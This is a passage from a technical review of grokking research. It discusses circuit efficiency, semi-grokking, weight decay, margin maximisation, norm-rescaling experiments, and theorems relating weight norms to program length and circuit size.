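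The relative strength of the two circuits also changed as predicted. Varma and colleagues estimated the generalising circuit's contribution by projecting the logits onto the trigonometric subspace, and attributed the rest to the memorising circuit. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the generalising logit to the memorising logit rose steadily over six orders of magnitude. The estimate is rough because both circuits favour the correct answer on training inputs, so the projection can count some memorising as generalising.

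Even so, if the formula for dividing strength applies, the size of the change is evidence about κ. With κ = 1.2, as in the simulations, a millionfold change in the ratio of strengths would require a hundredfold change in the relative norms, which seems a lot for datasets whose sizes differ by a factor of four. With κ closer to 2, the required change in norm would be much smaller and the transition would be sharper.

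A stricter test would have calculated the critical size from the efficiency measurements before running the ungrokking experiments. The experiments show a sharp transition, but they don't show that it falls where the measured norms are equal.

### Semi-grokking

The efficiency account allows semi-grokking but does not require it. In the lookup-table model, circuits share the strength only if κ is below 2. In that case, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size could reach middling accuracy, whereas with a higher κ it would either generalise or fail to.

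Testing which of these happens was difficult because networks take far longer to generalise as the dataset shrinks, the critical size varies between seeds, and a small change in the balance of the circuits has a large effect on accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that random variation would make the two circuits evenly matched in some of them. They used 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (about 12% to 16% of the table), with ten seeds for each.

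At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. In one example, test accuracy spiked several times, which Varma and colleagues could not explain, before settling at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues examined one such run in detail, choosing it as a clear example. The network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table. Test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to develop. They also expect that many of the six semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

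That makes the six runs weaker evidence for a stable mixture of two circuits, because middling accuracy can last for 10 million epochs and still be temporary. Varma and colleagues tested semi-grokking only on modular addition. They argue that the middling accuracies in their ungrokking runs make semi-grokking likely on other tasks too, but those runs started from networks that already had a generalising circuit.

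### Problems with a single critical size

The two sets of experiments give different estimates of how much data a network needs. A semi-grokking run, starting from random weights, reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 training pairs. Ungrokking runs, starting from a network that had already generalised, kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

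They also found that, in every run they compared, networks starting from the general solution ended with a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights. So training from random weights did not reach the best available solution on these small datasets, either because it needed longer or because it got stuck.

The lookup-table model cannot easily explain both this result and semi-grokking, because stable mixtures need κ below 2, while the starting point can affect the result only if κ is above 2. Dropping the assumption of fixed circuits could resolve this conflict. If different starting points lead to generalising circuits with different efficiencies, each run has its own critical size. That fits the variation between seeds but makes the theory harder to test, since we would need to know which circuit a network will find before we could predict its critical size.

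The efficiency account also assumes that no circuits fall between the quickly learned, inefficient memorising circuits and the slowly learned, efficient generalising ones. According to Varma and colleagues, this gap is why test accuracy changes so sharply. Intermediate circuits would let the network improve gradually.

Modular addition already has one possible exception. A circuit that memorises a + b and b + a together gives the right answer to any test question whose reversed form is in the training data. With 12% of the table used for training, it would answer about 12% of the test questions correctly. Varma and colleagues mention such circuits but count them as memorising. The effect on accuracy is small here, but other tasks could have more useful partial rules. Language modelling, for example, depends on many circuits for spelling, grammar and other skills. Varma and colleagues expect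 these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning, and note that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit fits all the training data.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The four tests date from 2023. Several later experiments found thresholds in dataset size or weight decay, but most of them covered only a limited amount of training, so the thresholds can reflect how quickly a network learns as well as which solution weight decay favours.

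In *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained on 25% or less of the modular addition or subtraction table did not generalise unless they were trained on the outputs of a network that already did. The paper treats 25% as the critical size, but its runs lasted at most 30,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues' network generalised with 12% of the table, though only after about 18 million epochs. The 25% threshold is therefore the limit for networks trained for up to 30,000 epochs, not the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

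Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found a similarly sharp dependence on data in a transformer with 11,856 weights. One task was to calculate ab + cd modulo 8 or modulo 10, with 10,000 possible inputs. With 2,000 training examples, all ten networks generalised modulo 8, but only four of ten did so modulo 10. With 3,000, all of them generalised with both moduli. This resembles a critical dataset size, but the runs lasted no more than 1,500 epochs, and Ootani did not measure how much norm the circuits needed. In runs on ordinary addition modulo 10, training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy, so those networks may have had little memorisation to replace.

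Later results on weight decay seem at first to contradict Varma and colleagues. As Ootani increased the decay, the share of networks that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimated from 210 runs that networks needed a decay strength of about 0.0158 to generalise within a set training length. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes a weight decay threshold for forming the frequencies that the rotation method uses.

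*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) varied the training settings most finely. It trained networks on addition modulo 23, combining 84 learning rates with 90 strengths of weight decay. All 7,560 runs used the same 368 of the 529 pairs as training data. Depending on the settings, networks memorised, generalised, fitted the training data and later stopped fitting it, or never fitted it. In the paper's examples, the network that memorised had a decay strength of about 0.00003, the one that generalised had 0.00012, and the one that stopped fitting its training data had 0.00125.

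These experiments show that the strength of weight decay can determine whether a network generalises in practice, but they do not refute the prediction that the critical dataset size is independent of weight decay. If decay is too weak, a run may end before the network has switched circuits. If it is too strong, the network cannot fit the training data, so the comparison between two successful circuits no longer applies. A decisive test would vary the decay between these extremes, train each network until it stops changing, and check whether the critical dataset size changes. The ungrokking experiments come closest to this test, because they start from a network that already generalises and so avoid the long wait for a rule to develop.

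Later work also supports Varma and colleagues' decision to run many seeds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) mapped how networks of different sizes learned modular division, using ten seeds for each of 1,736 combinations of network size and modulus. Using only five of the ten seeds changed the classification of 76 combinations. Ootani found that even the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect whether a network generalises. Changing the number of processor threads reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same seed, without detectably changing the overall share that generalised. The six semi-grokking runs show that middling accuracy can happen, but because outcomes are this sensitive, they give only a rough idea of how often.

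Networks can also stop generalising without any change in the training data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that this happened after around 10 million steps in networks trained without weight decay. Circuit efficiency cannot explain this collapse in the same way as ungrokking, because no weight penalty favoured the more efficient circuit.

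## Training without weight decay

In the efficiency account, the preference for the more efficient circuit comes from weight decay. If networks also grok without weight decay, either something else favours that circuit or efficiency is not the explanation. This objection looks stronger when the parameter norm rises while the network generalises, because the general solution is supposed to need a smaller norm.

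### Generalising while the norm rises

The best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Golechha found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the weight norm was increasing. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it.

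*When Data Falls Short* used distillation, which trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had already generalised on addition or subtraction modulo 113, using 35% of the table. The student learned the same operation modulo 107. Training matched its probabilities to the teacher's at the position of the operator symbol, so that it would learn something about the operation that wasn't specific to one modulus.

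Networks trained on 20% of the table without a teacher failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. With a teacher, they generalised quickly on both operations, even without weight decay, although weight decay improved their final accuracy. The students' weight norm rose throughout training when they had no weight decay. The paper concludes that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm, and that this contradicts other accounts, including that of Varma and colleagues.

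The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks trained on 30% of the table did not generalise within 15,000 iterations, so the paper's only examples of generalising with a rising norm are students. A teacher also changes the task, because the student has to fit a probability for every possible answer as well as a label. Storing all of these for each example probably requires a larger norm than storing the label alone. Memorising would then become less efficient than learning the rule at a smaller dataset size, so students could generalise from 20% of the table even if the critical size for ordinary training is higher.

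The paper also reports that the students' final norms were larger than their initial ones. But efficiency is a comparison between two circuits that produce equally large logits, and an untrained network does not yet produce useful logits.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. They trained a small network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. One penalty was the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which favours solutions with many weights at zero. Another was the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices with few independent directions. Both led to grokking, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay before generalisation. With the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the parameters rose even as the network generalised.

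The earlier linear model with features (1, 2) and target 5 shows how this can happen. Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 2), which have a parameter norm of 2.24 and an L1 norm of 3. An L1 penalty would then move the weights towards (0, 2.5), which also fits the example and where both norms are 2.5. If the true rule uses only the second feature, the model generalises better as its parameter norm increases.

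Notsawo and colleagues prove a general version of this two-stage process, under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights. At first, the gradient of the training loss is much larger than that of a weak penalty, so the network fits the data close to where it started. Once the loss gradient has nearly vanished, the penalty moves the weights towards the fitting solution that it favours. This second stage takes a number of steps proportional to

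1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

The network generalises only if the penalty favours the right kind of solution. When the task was to recover a rule that used only a few of many inputs, test error changed abruptly with weight decay alone, but the model did not learn the rule. The model did learn it with an L1 penalty, and deeper linear networks learned it with no explicit penalty.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with a fixed learning rate and varied the weight decay. Their results fit the predicted scaling.

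| Weight decay strength | Networks that generalised | Mean delay (steps) | Strength × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |

The product in the last column hardly changes as the strength of weight decay varies twentyfold. At a strength of 0.00001, the same relationship predicts a delay of about 2 million steps, so the three failures may only mean that the runs were too short. With no weight decay, however, the predicted delay is infinite, so grokking in that case needs another explanation.

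### Why cross-entropy enlarges the margin

One candidate is the implicit bias of gradient descent. With squared error, gradient descent stops once a linear model fits its data exactly, as in the example above. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point, because once a model classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing.

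Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear two-class models trained without a weight penalty on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. An example's margin is the model's score in favour of the correct class. Soudry and colleagues proved that, as the weights grow, their direction approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin in the training set for a given weight norm.

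An example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights grow, training therefore concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins. Each step adds multiples of those examples' features to the weights, which turns the weights towards a direction that gives those examples larger margins for the same norm. The turning stops when no other direction would make the smallest margin larger at that norm.

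The weights approach the best direction slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, the norm of the weights to log t, and the remaining distance from the best direction to 1/log t for almost all datasets. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand but the distance only halves. The solution can therefore keep improving long after the training loss looks negligible.

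Soudry and colleagues add that this can happen while the loss on unseen data is rising, as it was for much of the plateau in Power and colleagues' division run. As the weights grow, the model assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers, which raises the loss even if the direction of the weights is improving.

A larger margin matters because standard theorems limit the expected error of models that achieve large margins, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. Gradient descent moves towards a solution to which those theorems apply, but a larger margin does not guarantee that the model has found the right rule.

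### Efficiency without a penalty

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the argument to deep homogeneous networks. The outputs of these networks, which include ReLU networks without biases, grow as a fixed power of the weights. Lyu and Li call this power L, and it corresponds to κ in the lookup-table model.

With more than two possible answers, an example's margin is the lead of its correct logit over the highest wrong one. Scaling up the weights enlarges every margin without changing any answer, so comparing two networks fairly requires dividing out the effect of scale:

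normalised margin = smallest margin on the training data / (parameter norm)^L

Suppose L = 3, so that logits grow as the cube of the norm. A network with a margin of 8 and a norm of 2 has a normalised margin of 8/2³ = 1, while a network that needs a norm of 4 for the same margin has a normalised margin of 8/4³ = 0.125.

| Network | Norm | Margin | Normalised margin | Norm needed for a margin of 8 |
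|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 4 | 8 | 0.125 | 4 |
| Generalising | 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Generalising, larger weights | 5 | 125 | 1 | 2 |

The last column measures efficiency, and it gives the same ranking as the normalised margin. Varma and colleagues write a circuit's norm as P × w^(1/κ), where w is its strength and a smaller P means greater efficiency. Putting the margin in place of w and rearranging gives

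normalised margin = 1 / P^κ

The circuit with the smallest P therefore has the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li make the same connection by showing that maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to minimising the norm while keeping every training margin at 1 or more. Varma and colleagues' measure does not match the normalised margin exactly, because it averages the correct logit over examples, whereas the normalised margin depends only on the worst example. A few hard examples could greatly lower the normalised margin without much affecting the average.

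Suppose a network trains without weight decay and moves from the first row of the table to the last. Its norm rises from 4 to 5, but its normalised margin becomes eight times as large, so it would need only half its original norm to produce the original margin. A rising norm therefore does not by itself refute the efficiency account. A normalised margin that fell or stayed the same as the network generalised would count against it.

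Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent increases the normalised margin. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. The smoothed version replaces the worst example's margin with a quantity calculated from the total loss, and its difference from the original shrinks to zero as training continues.

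The proof splits each movement of the weights into a change in norm and a change in direction. If only the norm grows, the margin and the norm raised to the power L increase by the same factor, so their ratio, the normalised margin, stays the same. If the direction also changes, the loss falls by more than it would from growth in the norm alone. The margin then increases by a larger factor than the norm raised to the power L, so the normalised margin rises.

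Lyu and Li cite an earlier proof that, as the strength of weight decay approaches zero, the normalised margin of the best penalised solution for a homogeneous network approaches the largest possible value. So weak decay and no decay favour the same solution in theory, though training may take very different amounts of time to reach it.

The lookup-table model cannot grok without weight decay because the circuits' difference in efficiency enters the model only through the explicit penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the model's subweights, so an implicit bias acts on their norm. Both circuits need equally large subweights for a given strength, so this bias favours neither. In a real network, however, gradient descent adjusts the same weights that determine efficiency, so it can favour the efficient circuit without a penalty.

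The guarantee is weaker for deep networks than for linear ones. Lyu and Li show that the direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the basic conditions for a maximum, but such a point need not have the largest possible normalised margin. Training could therefore reach a less efficient solution. Their proof for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small training steps and does not cover biases.

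Lyu and Li also trained image networks on MNIST. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. It also rose in networks with biases, although the theorem does not apply to them.

This slow improvement could cause the delay in grokking. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking can happen when an early bias leads to an overfitting solution and a later bias corrects it. The proofs use large initial weights and small weight decay, but the paper notes that margin maximisation could provide the later bias in place of weight decay, though the transition might be less sharp.

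### When rounding errors stop training

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a network chooses among 113 answers and the correct logit leads all the others by 25, the other answers should share a probability of about 0.0000000016. But the 32-bit numbers common in training keep only about seven significant digits. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, therefore gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero and no longer pushes the correct logit up.

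In exact arithmetic, tiny differences of this kind continue to enlarge the margin. The theory extends to losses far smaller than those reached in ordinary training. In Lyu and Li's faster MNIST run, the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, while the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is around 10⁻³²⁴.

A network without weight decay might therefore stop improving because of rounding, even if gradient descent would eventually have led it to a general solution. Weight decay helps to avoid this by keeping the logits smaller. *When Data Falls Short* treats this as the main role of weight decay, citing *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025).

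Its experiments replace softmax with StableMax, a function from that work. Instead of raising *e* to the power of each logit, StableMax turns a positive logit x into x + 1 and a negative one into 1/(1 − x), then divides each result by the total. In the example above, if the wrong answers all have logits of 0, StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.19. The loss is still large, so training continues. Networks with StableMax generalised after about 6,000 iterations. Earlier studies needed on the order of 10,000, but they also differed in other ways.

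Rounding errors could explain why some networks trained without weight decay never generalise. They do not explain ungrokking, in which networks that had already learned a working rule lost it when the training set became small. Weight decay must therefore do more in ungrokking than keep the arithmetic accurate.

### Whether margins explain the rising norms

*When Data Falls Short* reports its students' norms but not their margins, so its results do not show whether the students became more efficient, since that depends on the ratio of the two. *Position* (2026), a paper about research methods in machine learning, proposes tracking the normalised margin after a network has fitted its training data. Doing this in a grokking run without weight decay would test the reply directly.

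Even if the ratio did rise, the theorems would not fully explain why. They require a loss that shrinks exponentially as margins grow, but with StableMax the loss shrinks much more slowly. The students were also trained to match their teacher's probabilities, which they can do with logits of a limited size, so this part of their training does not reward ever-larger margins. They were trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, and Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam changes the implicit bias. The extra information from the teacher is a simpler explanation for why the students generalised.

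A further difficulty is that transformers are not exactly homogeneous. Most have connections that let information skip a layer, so their logits combine paths of different lengths. Doubling all the weights might multiply the contribution of a path through two weight matrices by 4 and that of a path through four by 16, so no single power L describes the whole network. Scaling the weights in an attention layer also changes which inputs the network attends to, and biases break the scaling rule as well. A researcher could still compare the norms at which two transformers reach similar logits, as Varma and colleagues did, but the result might depend on the logit size chosen.

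### Does the norm cause the delay?

The margin argument explains how a network can become more efficient while its norm rises. Several studies from 2026 examined whether the size of the norm determines when a network generalises.

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small ReLU networks on modular addition and division and tracked the norm in 20 runs. Fourteen runs had a noticeable delay between memorising and generalising, and the norm fell during the delay in all 14. At the median, the norm at generalisation was 42% of its value at memorisation.

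All of Kataria's runs used weight decay, with strengths from 0.1 to 3, so we would expect the norm to fall whether or not the fall caused anything. The size of the fall is still informative. The networks have four layers of learned weights, including the one that represents the input numbers, and no biases, so their logits grow as the fourth power of the norm. At the median fall, the normalised margin (the margin divided by the fourth power of the norm) would have risen unless the margin dropped below about 3% of its earlier value.

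Kataria also found that the norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise (rank correlation 0.06). Networks whose norm fell faster did generalise sooner. With 14 runs, this is weak evidence against an effect of the norm at memorisation. The faster decline could also reflect stronger weight decay, which might speed up generalisation in other ways.

Manir and Rupa looked for a threshold weight norm at which networks generalise. They measured the typical size of a weight, the square root of the average squared weight, in five networks of the same width. It ranged from 0.0160 to 0.0254 when the networks generalised, although the delay before generalisation ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. They concluded that a network's width sets the threshold, while other choices determine how quickly training reaches it.

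Two networks generalised at nearly the same weight size, 0.0219 and 0.0225, but one took 6.9 times as long. The slower network used ReLU neurons and the faster one used GELU neurons, a smoother alternative. However, the faster network also had twice as much weight decay. A GELU network with the same weight decay as the ReLU network took 54,000 steps, which reduces the ratio to 3.3.

Each network was trained only once, and in every run the weights shrank quickly and then levelled off, so anything that happened late in training would have happened at a similar weight size. The two transformers differed most, at 0.0254 with weaker decay and 0.0160 with stronger decay, which suggests that the threshold also depends on decay strength.

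Testing whether the norm has a causal effect requires changing it directly, which Truong and colleagues did in small GELU networks learning addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table. In unmodified runs, the norm was about 54.6 when test accuracy reached 90%. They then trained networks with the same initial weights and data. Once these networks had memorised the data, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They repeated the experiment with a one-layer transformer, using its own reference norm.

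| Norm, relative to unmodified runs | Median steps to generalise, GELU network | Median steps to generalise, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

All 16 networks in each of these conditions generalised, so generalisation did not require a particular norm. But each 15% increase in the norm multiplied the time to generalise by about three in the GELU networks and ten in the transformers. At even higher norms, the delay grew more slowly. With the norm 30% above the reference, no GELU network had generalised by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. An experiment that stopped at step 20,000 would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalisation rather than delaying it.

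Networks held at the reference norm generalised at about the usual time, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay. Changing the norm once and then training as normal had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. Increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, much less than the effect of the norm across the range tested.

In this experiment, weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same fraction and the rescaling reverses that, so together they do not directly favour one circuit over another. But because the norm is fixed, a network that already fits its data can lower its loss only by producing better logits from the same norm, which generally means becoming more efficient. The fixed norm therefore favours efficient circuits, as weight decay normally does. These runs show that a network can generalise without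 its norm falling, but they do not show that it can do so when its norm is free to grow.

The long delays at high norms may have the same cause as the slow progress in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. Larger weights give larger logits, which leave less loss to drive further change. Truong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the separate finding in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* that logit size accounted for most of the extra delay with cross-entropy, though not with squared error.

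The effect depends on the architecture. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales internal activity to a standard size, so the size of the weights before that step has little effect on the output. When Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation to their transformer, the total weight norm at generalisation varied with the amount of data and the learning rate. Only the norm of the final weights, which come after the last normalisation and set the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two.

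The effect also depends on the task. Truong and colleagues tested sparse parity, in which the network must find a few relevant bits among many and report whether their product is positive or negative. Holding the norm high had the same effect on this task as using less weight decay. On modular addition, weaker decay could not reproduce the slow, high-norm runs. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that parity has general solutions at many norms, while the rotation method for addition works best at a particular scale.

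The norm is also not enough to predict how quickly a network generalises. Truong and colleagues cite experiments by Minegishi and others in which a sparse network, with many of its connections removed, generalised faster than a full network with the same norm. The arrangement of the weights must therefore matter as well as their size.

Some of the earlier evidence for the weight norm's role outside arithmetic now looks weaker too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on MNIST by starting with unusually large weights. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example by training a new final layer on each network's internal features and comparing its accuracy with that of the original layer. This was to see whether poor test accuracy came from the features or from how the network used them.

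On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, Chou and colleagues found that the network's features improved gradually well before test accuracy jumped, while the final layer was still biased towards the training data. On MNIST, the features became worse early in training, and the final layer did not match them well. Chou and colleagues attribute the late rise in accuracy to recovery from these problems, which were caused by the unusual training set-up. The MNIST result therefore shows that very large initial weights can delay good test accuracy, but not that the network first memorised the digits and then replaced that solution with a more efficient one.

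## Theorems linking small weights to short programs and small circuits

In the modular addition experiments, the norm needed for memorising grew with the dataset, while the norm needed for the rule did not. The experiments do not show why a rule should need a smaller norm than memorising, or whether this holds for other tasks. Two recent theorems offer a more general reason. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, the smallest possible norm depends on the length of the shortest program. For networks without such loops, a weighted norm limits the number of logic gates needed.

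### What a small norm rules out

Small weights alone do not make a function simple, because a weight with unlimited decimal places could store any amount of information in its digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The second is smaller but needs more digits when written as a fraction (1,117/50,000 instead of 1/10).

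Suppose every weight has to be a multiple of 0.1, up to some maximum size. Each nonzero weight then adds at least 0.01 to the squared norm, so a network with a squared norm of 1 has at most 100 nonzero weights. A short list of those weights and their positions describes the network, and therefore the function it computes.

Musat makes this link precise for looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. A looped transformer passes its internal values through the same block of layers again and again, and gains one position of working memory each time. With no limit on the number of repetitions, it can run any computer program. The theorem says that if a function's shortest program is K bits long, then for large K

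smallest squared norm / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The left side measures the squared norm in minimal weights, which have size δ. One half of the proof shows that the norm cannot be much smaller than this, and the other shows that it need not be much larger.

### From a network to a program

Take a looped transformer whose squared norm equals that of N minimal weights, so it has at most N nonzero weights. A program can compute the same function if it contains a general simulator for looped transformers and a list of this network's weights. Musat compresses the list as follows:

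1. Delete every neuron that has no nonzero incoming weights, since it always outputs zero. Each weight matrix now has at most about N rows and N columns.
2. Record how many nonzero weights each row contains. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
3. Record the column of each nonzero weight. A number up to N takes log₂ N bits, so the columns take about N log₂ N bits in total.
4. Record the weights' values, which again takes a number of bits proportional to N.

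For large N, the column positions take up most of the program, so its length is about N log₂ N bits. The shortest program cannot be longer than this one, so K is at most about N log₂ N, which means N is at least about K / log₂ K.

### From a program to a network

The other half of the proof starts with a program and builds a network that runs it. The value of a fixed-precision weight can store only a few bits, but its position in the weight matrix can store more. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million positions, so the position of a single nonzero weight can store almost 20 bits.

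Musat's network stores the program as a pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a square matrix. It keeps two pointers, one to a row and one to a column. On each pass through the loop, it reads the entry where they meet, copies it into working memory and moves the pointers on. Once the whole pattern is in memory, another part of the network, a simulated computer, decodes and runs the program. This part needs the same number of weights for every program, so its share of the norm becomes negligible as programs get longer.

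A larger matrix stores more bits per nonzero weight but needs more weights for the pointers. Musat uses a matrix with about K/(log₂ K)² rows. As K grows, the weights for the pointers become negligible and the number of nonzero weights approaches K / log₂ K, which matches the limit from the other half.

The same formula holds if the norm sums absolute weights instead of squared weights, because the networks with the smallest norm consist almost entirely of weights of the smallest nonzero size, so both norms measure the number of nonzero weights. In ordinary training, where precision is much finer, the two norms can move in opposite directions, as they did in Notsawo and colleagues' experiments.

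### A program of a million bits

Suppose K is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 bits. Its base-2 logarithm is 20, so the formula gives about 52,000 minimal weights. If δ is 0.1, the squared norm is about 524 and the norm is about 23.

These figures ignore lower-order terms, which are still large at this size. Solving N log₂ N = K exactly gives 65,536 minimal weights, 25% more than the formula. The other parts of the weight list would lower that figure by an amount the proof does not specify. The network in the other half of the proof has a matrix with 2,622 rows and about 387,000 nonzero weights, and its pointers and reading mechanism need up to 29,000 more. That total is about eight times the formula's figure, even without the simulated computer.

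Musat chose the matrix size to make the proof work for very large K, so a different size would reduce the total. With Musat's choice, the number of nonzero weights in the matrix is within a factor of two of the formula only for programs of about 13 trillion bits or more. The theorem therefore describes how the smallest norm grows but does not predict the norm of a network of practical size.

This growth helps explain why memorising needs more norm as the dataset grows. Most sets of random labels cannot be compressed, and each label with 113 possible values takes about 6.8 bits. By the formula, storing 1,000 such labels needs about 535 minimal weights, and storing 3,000 needs about 1,430. A program for modular addition stays the same length however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues measured this pattern.

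However, the theorem cannot predict their critical dataset size. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had one layer and no loop. Addition modulo 113 also has such a short program that the simulated computer would account for nearly all the norm in Musat's construction. Efficiency also depends on the size of the logits, but Musat considers only which answer has the highest score.

### Weight decay as compression

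Few functions have short descriptions, so a network with a small norm is unlikely to fit a large dataset by luck. Musat uses this to show that if a network with N minimal weights fits n training examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples from the same source is very probably below about (N log₂ N)/n, ignoring lower-order terms. A network with 52,000 minimal weights would need about 8 million examples for this bound to fall below 10%.

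Similar guarantees hold for any method of describing functions that is fixed before anyone sees the data, even one that gives complicated functions the shortest descriptions. They hold because there are few short descriptions, not because the functions are simple, so they do not supply the theorem about simplicity that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing.

Musat also shows that weight decay can act as data compression. One way to transmit the training labels is to send a program that predicts them, followed by corrections for its errors. The best program minimises the total number of bits sent. Minimising cross-entropy plus a weight penalty does almost as well if the penalty for each minimal weight is about the logarithm of the smallest total. For example, if the smallest total is a million bits, the penalty should be about 20 bits per minimal weight. An engineer would not know this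 total in advance, but a rough guess is enough, since doubling the guess only raises the penalty to 21 bits.

"Almost as well" means that the ratio of the two totals approaches 1 as tasks get more complex. An excess of 1% on a million bits is still 10,000 bits, enough to store about 1,500 answers modulo 113. The function with the lowest penalised loss may therefore still include some memorised answers.

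### Small circuits in residual networks

Most networks do not loop, so the number of logic gates is a more natural measure of their complexity than program length. Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* relates the number of gates to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running set of values.

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate a function of real numbers, so Jacot counts the gates needed to keep the error below ε. This count often grows in proportion to 1/ε^γ, where a larger γ means a harder function. Halving ε multiplies the number of gates by 4 if γ is 2 and by 16 if γ is 4.

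Jacot turns a network into a circuit by first removing most of its connections. In an informal version of the argument, we multiply the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, then add up the results to get a total, R. We then remove connections at random, keeping the important ones more often and strengthening those that remain to compensate. With the best removal rates, about (R/ε)² connections are enough to keep the error below ε, however large the original network was. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections. A circuit can reproduce this smaller network with a similar number of gates, apart from logarithmic factors. The full proof uses a more complicated version of R that also controls how errors grow through later layers.

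Jacot converts a circuit into a network by replacing each AND with a minimum, each OR with a maximum and each NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these operations. Other parts of the network convert real inputs into binary digits and interpolate between the circuit's outputs.

The two directions do not match exactly, so translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, ignoring smaller factors. If the smallest adequate circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R may therefore lead to one with about a million. Jacot suspects this happens only when the circuit's intermediate steps are highly irregular.

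A small R favours functions that are smooth as well as simple. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates, but a network needs a large R to approximate the jump closely. Ordinary weight decay does not minimise R directly, because it penalises each weight according to its size alone, regardless of its effect on the output.

### Harder than Monte Carlo

No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits a dataset does much better than brute force. Jacot argues that this search may be easier in one respect for harder functions.

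Monte Carlo methods estimate an average by random sampling. Their error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Jacot calls a function "harder than Monte Carlo" if γ is above 2, meaning that the number of gates it needs grows faster than 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

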